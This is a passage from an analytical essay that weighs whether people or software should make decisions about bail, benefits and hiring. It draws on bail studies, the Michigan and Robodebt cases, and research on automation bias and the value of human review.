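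The experiments support using a simple method. The one they tested let anyone work out how much each factor mattered and how changing it would affect the result. John did not receive a statement of reasons, so the experiments do not show that a written explanation of a complex method would have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what explained the gap in the bail experiment. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained 29.3 per cent of it, and doubts about its thoroughness 27.3 per cent. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12 per cent, and whether John felt he had a voice explained only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on strong assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data. If they are roughly right, people mostly worry that the algorithm will get the case wrong, and evidence of its accuracy might reassure them. However, participants read about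 someone else's case, and people who faced jail themselves might care more about having a voice.

Most systems in courts and benefits offices advise a person instead of replacing one. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) therefore included a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 people, this arrangement closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges, even when the judge hardly reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated hybrid decisions much like human ones.

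The 2026 experiments support human involvement as a way to win public acceptance, but they also show that an organisation could win it with little effort. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. If the public is as satisfied with a cursory check as with a careful review, regulators cannot use perceived fairness to judge whether human involvement is meaningful.

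### Accountability

A claimant who suffers from a wrong decision may want someone to explain it, correct it and accept the consequences. This gives another argument for a human decision:

1. When a wrong decision harms someone, somebody must answer for it.
2. Software cannot answer for anything, because it cannot accept blame, pay compensation or lose its job.
3. People can answer only for decisions that they made themselves.
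4. So a person must make each decision.

The third premise is false as stated. The Dutch regulator fined Uber for suspensions that it found no employee had decided. Parents, employers and manufacturers also answer for things they did not personally do. Naming a decision-maker does have a real advantage, because that person can face the driver's questions now, while a fine can arrive years later and comes out of company funds. But a company can also name someone who must answer questions about its software.

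Involving a person in an automated decision may even make accountability worse. The nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure they could barely control, which protects the system and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Nevada planned to have a human referee review a tool's recommendation, then sign and issue the ruling. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW. A referee who disagreed with the recommendation would have to revise the document, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The investigation might improve the tool, but it would also make disagreeing more trouble than agreeing. If the tool misread a transcript and the referee missed the error in a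 five-minute review, the referee's name would be on the ruling, even though the agency chose both the tool and the time limit.

Green (2021) argues that human oversight lets vendors and government agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. Green proposes holding institutions responsible before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan.

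Huq also prefers to regulate the system as a whole. Huq doubts the common hope that a right to a human decision would curb the power of large organisations over individuals, because scattered people under pressure from a government or company seldom manage to use individual rights together. Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance.

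That standard would need more detail before a court could apply it, as Huq acknowledges, and an industry's common standard may be low. But it addresses the causes of error better than requiring a signature does. Accountability requires compensation, a way to correct mistakes, and named people with real control over the system. The accountability argument supports a human decision in each case only if the person who signs has the time and authority to decide otherwise. Better models do not affect this argument much, because even an excellent model cannot pay compensation.

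### Mercy

Suppose a tenant loses housing benefit for reporting a change of income two weeks late. The rule is clear and the software has applied it correctly, but the tenant was late because their child had died. Many people would want someone to overlook the delay. The argument from mercy generalises this reaction:

1. A rule that is fair in general will sometimes be too harsh in a particular case.
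2. A humane system therefore needs someone who may decline to apply the rule.
3. Only a person can show mercy.
4. So some person must have the power to set aside what the software decides.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. An office could program an exception for bereaved tenants, but that would only be another rule. A tenant who met its conditions would be entitled to the exception and would not need mercy.

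The claim that only a person can show mercy is weaker for a language model with an open instruction, such as to waive a penalty whenever it would be cruel, because the model could consider circumstances that no programmer had listed. Its waiver might count as mercy if only the result matters, but would be at best an imitation if mercy requires compassion from someone who could have chosen to be strict. A tenant facing eviction would probably accept the waiver even if it were an imitation.

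Huq rejects mercy as a basis for a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. Mercy is also increasingly rare even in criminal justice, where it fits most naturally, so Huq sees no reason to start reviving it with algorithms. But people who aren't entitled to mercy may still have a right to ask for it, as a prisoner may have a right to ask for a pardon. A tenant could similarly have a right to put their case to someone with the power to waive the rule.

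After software decides on a benefits penalty, an official could still hear a request for mercy, as long as the penalty has not already caused harm. But the official cannot show mercy if the law gives them no discretion, so the law would have to change first. Discretion would probably also bring some unfairness, since officials may be kinder to people who plead well or who resemble them.

### Role reversal

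Some defenders of human judgement do not expect it to stay better than machine judgement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, think that the usual argument, that people catch errors which machines miss, will wear thin as technology improves. They rely instead on an idea about democracy:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn.
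2. Software is not liable to be judged in this way, because it cannot go to prison or lose its home.
3. So software should not judge people.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that a verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves because the person judging can imagine being the one judged. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at a defendant and think, "there but for the grace of God go I". They suggest, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once robots also stand trial.

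Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves. Role reversal may be necessary for democratic government when people judge, but AI judges might achieve the same ends by other means. For example, one purpose may be to discourage judges from being callous or favouring their own class. An AI judge has no class to favour, and the public could test it for harshness before using it.

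Henderson and Brennan-Marquez regard role reversal as a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines produced better results in every respect. Improvements in AI could not settle the disagreement over whether reciprocity between judge and judged is valuable in itself. Someone who holds that it is must also accept that some people will suffer from mistakes a machine would have avoided. Accepting those mistakes seems easier to defend for a murder trial, where citizens condemn one of their own, than for a benefit calculation.

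Apart from jurors, human decision-makers often fail this test too, because they are unlikely to face the kind of decision they make. A recruiter will probably apply for jobs again, but a senior manager at a delivery company is unlikely ever to work as one of its couriers. Under this argument, a person must make the decision beforehand, and that person must be someone who could plausibly be subject to a similar one. If a courier were accused of fraud, a panel that included other couriers would therefore be preferable to a manager who could not be suspended in the same way.

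## Arguments for letting a machine decide alone

Anyone who prefers human decisions when machines make fewer mistakes has to justify the extra mistakes to the people they harm. Suppose a benefits office's software would wrongly refuse 3 per cent of claims and its officials 5 per cent. In a year with 100,000 claims, insisting on officials would deny 2,000 more people money they were due. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that legislators are keenest to require a human in the loop when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in high-stakes fields such as health care, transport and public administration. Supporters of automation also cite consistency, speed and the ease of correcting a single system.

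### Accuracy

The argument from accuracy is the simplest:

1. Some decisions depend on a fact or a prediction, such as whether a defendant will return to court.
2. Software gets some of these right more often than officials do.
3. Officials who can overrule the software bring back some of the mistakes it would have avoided.
4. Nothing else about these decisions is important enough to justify the extra mistakes.
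5. So software should make them alone.

Most of the research concerns whether software makes fewer mistakes than people. Bail became a standard test because courts make millions of bail decisions a year, and each depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model's predictions with the decisions of judges in New York City.

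Comparing a model's decisions with a judge's is hard because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if free. The researchers dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose two judges hear 1,000 cases each, and the lenient one releases 900 people while the strict one releases 800. The researchers know how all 900 behaved, so they can have the model pick the 100 riskiest to jail and compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the strict judge released. If the model's 800 committed fewer crimes, the model chose better than the strict judge, and the researchers didn't have to guess how the people the lenient judge jailed would have behaved.

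This method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter. To estimate what would happen if a model freed people whom judges had jailed, researchers must make assumptions about how those people would have behaved. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that isn't in the records, such as a threat the defendant made in court.

In one simulation, a model reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Huq cites a similar estimate that a model could have cut the share of released domestic violence defendants who reoffended from 20 to 10 per cent.

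Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States where judges see an algorithm's recommendation but can override it. They estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone and released the same share of defendants as each judge. The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The algorithm would have done better than 90 per cent of the judges, while the rest outperformed it, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked.

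A randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, however, provides evidence against letting a machine decide alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used the trial's cases to estimate how algorithms would have performed without the judge. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have led to worse decisions about who should have to pay cash bail. The language model is older than those now available, but that does not explain the result for the risk score.

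The results may not conflict, because Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model they built with judges at equal rates of jailing, while the trial tested a risk score whose recommendations could be harsher or more lenient than the judge's. But together they suggest that anyone who claims software is more accurate than officials has to show it for the particular tool and office.

Gains in a simulation may also shrink in practice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on criminal justice and concluded that AI aids for judges have so far changed bail and sentencing outcomes only slightly, if at all. Supporters of full automation could reply that judges are free to ignore the aids.

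Even a system that is more accurate than human decision-makers will wrong some people. Huq observes that American courts judge accuracy by the whole process, which only has to keep the risk of error across all cases acceptably low. On this view, a defendant whom software wrongly jails cannot demand a human judge on grounds of accuracy if judges make more mistakes overall.

### The choice of what to predict

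A model that accurately predicts one outcome could worsen others that a bail judge may care about more, such as violent crime or racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

Many decisions have no such check. Huq thinks machine decisions are inappropriate where nobody can define the outcome to predict, and mentions the objection that software for rating teachers has no sound measure of what a teacher contributes. Predictions also provide little information about causes. A model may correctly identify the tenants most likely to lose their homes, but a housing office with limited funds needs to know which of them a payment would keep in their homes.

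*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) argues that making decisions about people by predicting their future should count as illegitimate until someone justifies it, and that some applications need more justification than others. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation seems right for adverse decisions, since it chose what to predict and holds the data.

Past bias can also enter a model through its training data. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City was due to the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. A model trained to copy those decisions would copy the disparity. Training it on what defendants did after release avoids this, but the records may still be biased if police arrest Black people more readily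 for the same conduct.

The same finding can support automation, because the biased decision-makers were people. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the inference that machines would decide better than flawed humans, partly because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their objection is strongest where an official has discretion and weaker where the law limits the official to making a prediction. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied, for example, could consider only the risk of misconduct.

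### Job interviews by a voice agent

The largest recent experiment was in hiring, though it automated the interview and not the decision. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment, run with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. It covered 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

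*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, reports that the firm received 70,884 applications and that the researchers randomised the 67,056 eligible ones. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who had no choice of interviewer. Those the AI interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer and 18 per cent more likely to start work, although professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The number who stayed at least a month also rose by 18 per cent, so the extra recruits seem to have been about as likely as the others to stay that long.

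The experiment is good evidence that software can collect information from applicants better than recruiters do. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the agents as "information-collection technologies". The experiment did not test whether software would choose better among applicants. The results also come from one firm, one country and one kind of job, in which speaking clearly to a stranger is much of the work.

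### Consistency between like cases

Most people accept that an office should treat like cases alike. Officials often fail to do this, because two officials may decide the same file differently, and one official may decide it differently on different days. A model with fixed settings gives the same output for the same input. If consistency is an important part of fairness, that is a reason to let the model decide and not to let officials overrule it, since each official would do so differently.

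In the bail research, Angelova and colleagues found an example of inconsistency among judges. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became much more likely to jail other defendants who were plainly low-risk, although the earlier case gave almost no information about them. Misconduct rates did not detectably change.

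*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the criminal sentences that several models proposed with those of human judges. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own. The researchers concluded that models can be more accurate if users prompt them properly.

The result is stronger evidence that a machine is consistent than that it is accurate. If three judges give two, four and nine years for the same offence, the average is five. A program that always gave five years would match that average exactly, even if the just sentence was two.

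In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied whether the case portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which was strongly affected by precedent. Law students had responded as the model did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

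University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on further tests that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. In one, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

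A claimant should want this for a routine benefit calculation. But where a rule leaves room for judgement, departing from its plain reading may be a sensible use of discretion rather than an error. Posner asked the audience whether they would want law students as judges. The result for GPT-4o also bears on the argument from mercy, because a model that disregards sympathy will not help a bereaved tenant who reported a change of income late. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond better when explicitly told to consider hardship.

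Software can also treat identical cases differently when they are worded differently. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models interpret legal texts and found that changing the format of a question could lead to very different conclusions. Two tenants with identical circumstances will describe them in different words, so an office that wants consistency has to make sure that the wording does not affect the decision. It could have the software extract the relevant facts into a fixed form, let the tenant correct them, and base the decision on the form alone.

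### When every decision has the same flaw

A consistent system also repeats its mistakes. Suppose the office with 100,000 claims switches to the software that wrongly refuses 3 per cent, and all 3,000 mistakes affect people paid every four weeks. These claimants receive two payments in one month of the year, and the software counts both as ordinary monthly income, which puts the claimants over the limit. The switch cuts mistakes from 5,000 to 3,000, but these claimants will get the same wrong answer however often they apply. When officials decide, a second application may reach someone who notices the pay dates. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which applied one faulty method of averaging income across the welfare system, is the best-known example of an automated system repeating a mistake.

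If software makes 3,000 identical mistakes, they are easier to find and reverse than 5,000 unrelated mistakes by officials. A sensible office would therefore try new software on a small share of claimants first and look for clusters of errors before extending it.

Identical systems can also shut one person out of many organisations. Suppose an applicant has a 20 per cent chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If the employers' recruiters judge independently, the chance of ten rejections is about 11 per cent. If all ten use the same model in the same way, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The employers may hold just as many interviews, but the same applicants get them all. Each employer's own figures would look normal, so only a regulator or researcher who compared several employers could detect the problem.

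Applicants also learn what a system rewards. *Better Together* (2025), which tests AI interviews in recruitment, cites research in which 78 per cent of job seekers had considered overstating their skills and 60 per cent admitted claiming in-demand skills they lacked. Exaggeration may fool only some recruiters, but a trick that works on one widely used model works at every employer that uses it, and applicants can share it online. The model's accuracy could then fall without any change to the software.

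Explaining to borrowers which factors lowered their credit score helps them correct mistakes, but it also shows them what to fake. The risk is smaller if the factor is hard to fake and worth encouraging, such as paying debts on time.

Software can also make it harder for applicants to exaggerate. In *Better Together*, an AI interviewer asked applicants standard questions and follow-ups based on their answers, then wrote a report for the recruiter. Recruiters who saw the reports chose people with weaker résumés but skills that the AI had rated more highly. The accuracy of those ratings depends on how well applicants can rehearse for the interview, which may change as they get used to it.

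### Speed and access

Delay harms people as well as mistakes do, and an argument for automation follows from this:

1. A decision that comes too late can be as harmful as a wrong one.
2. Many offices do not have enough officials to decide promptly.
3. Software can decide within seconds, at any hour and at little cost.
4. So people who now wait would be better off if software decided, even if it made somewhat more mistakes.

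Some people wait years for decisions in administrative proceedings, according to The Regulatory Review. It also reports that the online marketplace eBay has a fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, and that customers who need the tool are more likely to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. That may be partly because frequent traders have more disputes, and a dispute about a parcel is very different from one about rent. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for resolving disputes, and such platforms are expected to be faster and much cheaper. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a quick decision by software may be better than no decision.

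Many people prefer the machine when given the choice. Nearly four in five applicants who could choose their interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment picked the AI, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They could book those interviews sooner. But about 7 per cent of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's notes as those from human interviews, so automating the interviews moved some of the work to the review stage.

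Having a machine prepare decisions for a person to sign may save most of the time that full automation would. By AUSPUBLAW's figures, Nevada's planned tool for unemployment benefit would let one referee sign 36 times as many rulings. Removing the referee would save only another five minutes per case. The stronger argument for removing the referee is that a five-minute review may achieve too little to justify the time it takes.

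Speed can also increase the number of adverse decisions. Huq notes that relying on machines makes it cheaper to exercise state power, while a right to a human decision adds friction. A benefits office whose officials can investigate 5,000 claimants a year has to choose the most suspicious ones. Software could investigate all 500,000 claimants, and if it wrongly stopped payments to only 1 per cent of them, 5,000 people would lose their benefits. Huq adds that whether this friction is desirable depends on the activity. It helps claimants when it slows a decision to stop their payments, but harms them when it delays their first payment.

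Automation can give an organisation easier access to applicants while creating more work for them. In *Better Together*, only about a quarter of the people invited to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview completed it. Once interviewing costs an employer almost nothing, it can invite everyone, and the applicants have to spend the time. Speed is therefore a convincing reason to let software decide alone on approvals and on disputes that would otherwise go unheard, but a weak reason to let it refuse people without human involvement.

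### Auditing and correcting one system

Bias and mistakes may be easier to find and fix in software than in officials, who can be biased or mistaken for years without anyone noticing. An auditor can run the same software on thousands of invented cases, changing one fact at a time, such as the applicant's age, to see whether the result changes. Officials can't judge the same case twice with a fresh mind, and they may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Once an auditor finds a fault in the software, one correction applies to every later decision, whereas an office with 2,000 officials has to retrain each of them, which may not work. If this advantage is real, software that is no better than officials today could become better within a few years.

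According to The Regulatory Review, bias in machine learning can, at least in principle, be corrected mathematically. Huq also doubts that machines are more opaque than people, and the bail research lends support. To measure racial bias among judges, Arnold and colleagues had to develop new statistical tools and rely on the chance assignment of cases. Someone with access to a model could run it on the same defendants, though they still would not know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

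*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of about 497,000 records matching candidates with vacancies in a public employment service from 2017 to 2022. The groups fared equally overall, but there were disparities by salary and age, and for people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, which a careless auditor could have missed. The process had seven stages, some of them automated, and the audit could not separate the effects of the vendor, the staff and the data. It also had no information on what employers later did. An automated system is easier to audit than thousands of officials only if it is a single system and someone keeps the right records.

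A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as Posner also warned in the lecture, and the same is true of people. An auditor should therefore test what either does when the facts change and give less weight to their explanations.

The argument that a machine can be corrected depends on the organisation having a motive to correct it. A lender has a commercial reason to fix a model that is too strict, because it is losing good customers. A benefits office that fixes such a model may have to ask for a larger budget. A correction also applies only to later decisions, so people whom the old version refused are no better off unless the organisation reopens their cases.

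### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

To make these advantages enforceable in court, Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, instead of a right to a human one, where machines are suitable decision-makers. The software would have to meet Huq's minimum standards for training data and performance, and comply with due process, privacy and equality requirements. Huq accepts that many government systems are badly flawed, but argues that the law should push agencies to repair them instead of going back to officials who are no better.

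"Well-calibrated" also has a narrower meaning in statistics. A model is calibrated if its risk estimates match how often the predicted outcome occurs, so that, for example, about 20 per cent of the people given a 20 per cent risk do what was predicted. Calibration in this sense is not enough for Huq's purpose. If 10 per cent of claimants committed fraud, a model that gave every claimant a 10 per cent risk would be calibrated, but it could not distinguish honest claimants from dishonest ones.

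Huq left the details for later work. To honour the right, an organisation would probably have to measure at least the following:

- Wrong refusals and wrong approvals, counted separately, for both the software and the officials it would replace.
- The same errors for each group, including combinations such as older people on low pay.
- Whether the answer stays the same when someone describes the same facts differently.
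- Whether accuracy holds up after applicants have had time to adapt.
- How long the organisation takes to find a fault, and how many of the affected people it then compensates.

Wrong refusals are hard to count for the same reason as in the bail research. A lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It could find out, at some cost, by lending to a small random sample of applicants just below its cutoff. A benefits office could give a random sample of refusals to two experienced officials who do not know what the software decided, and have a third settle any disagreement.

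Comparing the error rates of officials and software requires large samples. If officials wrongly refuse 5 per cent of claimants and the software 4 per cent, an evaluator needs about 6,700 checked cases from each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would take about 337,000 claims to produce that many cases from a group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants. A small council could not test its software this thoroughly alone and would have to pool results with others that use the same product.

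Equality also needs a definition, because Huq notes that the most common measures of false positives cannot all be made equal between groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants in one group commit fraud, and 200 of the 1,000 in another. In each group, a model catches 80 per cent of the fraud, and half of the people it flags are guilty. It wrongly flags 80 of the 900 honest claimants in the first group, or 9 per cent, and 160 of the 800 in the second, or 20 per cent. An honest person in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups. Equalising that risk while still catching 80 per cent of the fraud in each group would make flags less reliable in one group than in the other. Officials who made as many mistakes would face the same conflict. Someone has to choose which measure matters more, and a legislature is better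 placed to do so than a software vendor.

The right would be easier to enforce if the organisation had to publish these measurements before using the software, because a refused claimant could not produce them. Even then, the right would not fully protect someone like Catherine Taylor, whose housing application failed because of a mistaken background check. A low overall error rate would not have revealed the error in her file, so she would also have needed a way to get it corrected.

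## Whether human review improves the outcome

Most limits on automated decisions are based on the assumption that a human reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. A person caught the mistake in Catherine Taylor's file, but reviewers can also reverse correct decisions, so such examples do not show that review improves decisions overall.

### When review does more good than harm

Suppose software flags 1,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, of which 800 are fraudulent and 200 are honest. An official reviews them all and reverses 10 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones. This clears 20 honest claimants but lets 40 fraudulent claims through, so the number of errors rises from 200 to 220. Errors rise because there are four times as many right flags as wrong ones, and the official is only twice as likely to reverse a wrong one.

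The review may still be worthwhile, because some errors do more harm than others. If wrongly flagging an honest claimant does three times as much harm as missing a fraudulent one, the review reduces the total harm from 600 units (200 × 3) to 580 (180 × 3, plus 40).

In general, let *W* be the number of wrong flags and *R* the number of right ones. The reviewer reverses a share *w* of the wrong flags and a share *r* of the right ones, and a wrong flag costs *k* times as much as a missed case. Review lowers the total cost of errors if

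*k* × *w* × *W* > *r* × *R*.

In the example, this holds whenever *k* is greater than 2. Review also takes staff time and delays decisions, so in practice the reviewer has to do somewhat better than this.

The condition becomes harder to meet as software improves. If a new version made only 40 wrong flags in 1,000, the same official would clear 4 of the 40 honest claimants and let 48 fraudulent claims through. Even with wrong flags counting triple, the review would raise the weighted error total from 120 to 156.

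A reviewer must also be able to tell wrong flags from right ones. Reversing flags at random reduces the total harm only if the flags are so unreliable that cancelling all of them would reduce it more.

### Experiments with people and AI

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, policy documents and manuals that call for such oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and concluded that most research suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them. In one study that Green cites, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

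Green selected studies to make an argument and did not combine their results statistically. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer would.

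The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They reached a similar result from almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium by convention.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
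| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

On these figures, giving AI to officials who now decide without help would probably improve their decisions. But a law that puts an official in charge of software may make decisions worse than the software would make alone, depending on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

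One experiment in the 2024 analysis illustrates the pattern well because it used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When it was identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

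These averages combine widely varying results, and many of the experiments used tasks that had little in common with deciding a benefit claim. Most performance measures also ignore which errors do more harm, so the official who raised errors from 200 to 220 but reduced the total harm would count as a failure. For the 2026 analysis, AI agents screened the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the numbers may be wrong, but the overall pattern is fairly credible because it agrees with the 2024 analysis.

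### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied real bail decisions in an American city, where judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. On average, these overrides raised misconduct by defendants. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release someone and more than half of recommendations to detain. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

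The 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the algorithm's data in much the same way but differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warning signs pretrial staff had noted. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

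Most of the judges made worse decisions because they saw information that the algorithm did not. People often defend human review because a person can see what the data leave out, but this extra information helps only reviewers who know which parts of it matter.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge either demanded cash bail or released the person without it. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent when the judge could see it, but the error rate did not detectably change.

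The judge also overrode many harsh recommendations, releasing people without bail in 162 of the 335 cases where the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail. The score's main weakness when used alone was recommending cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble, so human review seems to have corrected the tool here. An average effect near zero can also hide differences between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found tentative signs that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

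As in the experiments, review helped in the court where the judge was better than the tool and did harm in the court where most judges were worse. An organisation therefore cannot know whether review will help until it has measured how well both its software and its reviewers perform.

Judges do not seem to defer too readily to algorithms. Dyevre found no sign of over-reliance in the research on courts, and cites a study in which the influence of the algorithm's recommendations declined over time. But judges have high status and are used to deciding for themselves, while a benefits clerk or a junior recruiter has much less freedom to disagree.

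### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud. In 2017 the agency reported, after a review, that 85 per cent of 40,195 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

The error rate was half as high in cases that staff handled, but their involvement may not be the reason. The agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received those with clearer evidence of fraud. Even if staff involvement explains the whole difference, nearly 10,000 people were falsely accused after an employee had taken part in the decision.

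The software was also so inaccurate that almost any review would have helped. With 85 wrong findings for every 15 right ones, even reversing findings at random would have reduced the number of errors, and cancelling every finding would have reduced it further. The Michigan case is a better example of why an agency should test software before using it than of what good reviewers can do.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

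Automation bias can make a reviewer accept wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience, so expertise may reduce automation bias but does not remove it.

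A heavy workload makes it harder for reviewers to override a system's decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Each jobseeker had an adviser with formal authority to change the result, but according to the EDPS, advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

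Targets can also discourage staff from looking for mistakes. Employees on Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but managers rewarded them for the number they issued, and many sent notices without a proper review. In a more recent study for the European Commission, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI. They were no more likely to follow a fair AI than an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests first. A reviewer with the same priorities will not correct a system that favours the company at an applicant's expense.

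Fear of blame also encourages officials to uphold the software's flags. They can point to the software if a flag was wrong, but may have to answer for clearing a claimant who turns out to be a fraudster. Albright studied courts where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, which fits the idea that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake.

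More public attention does not necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they returned to normal. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves at the expense of people they would have released a few months earlier.

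Even a diligent and independent reviewer may have nothing to check the system's output against. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same position in a process can differ in whether they judge a case separately from the system or through it. An official who sees only the software's figure for a tenant's income cannot discover that one payment was back pay, however much time they have.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

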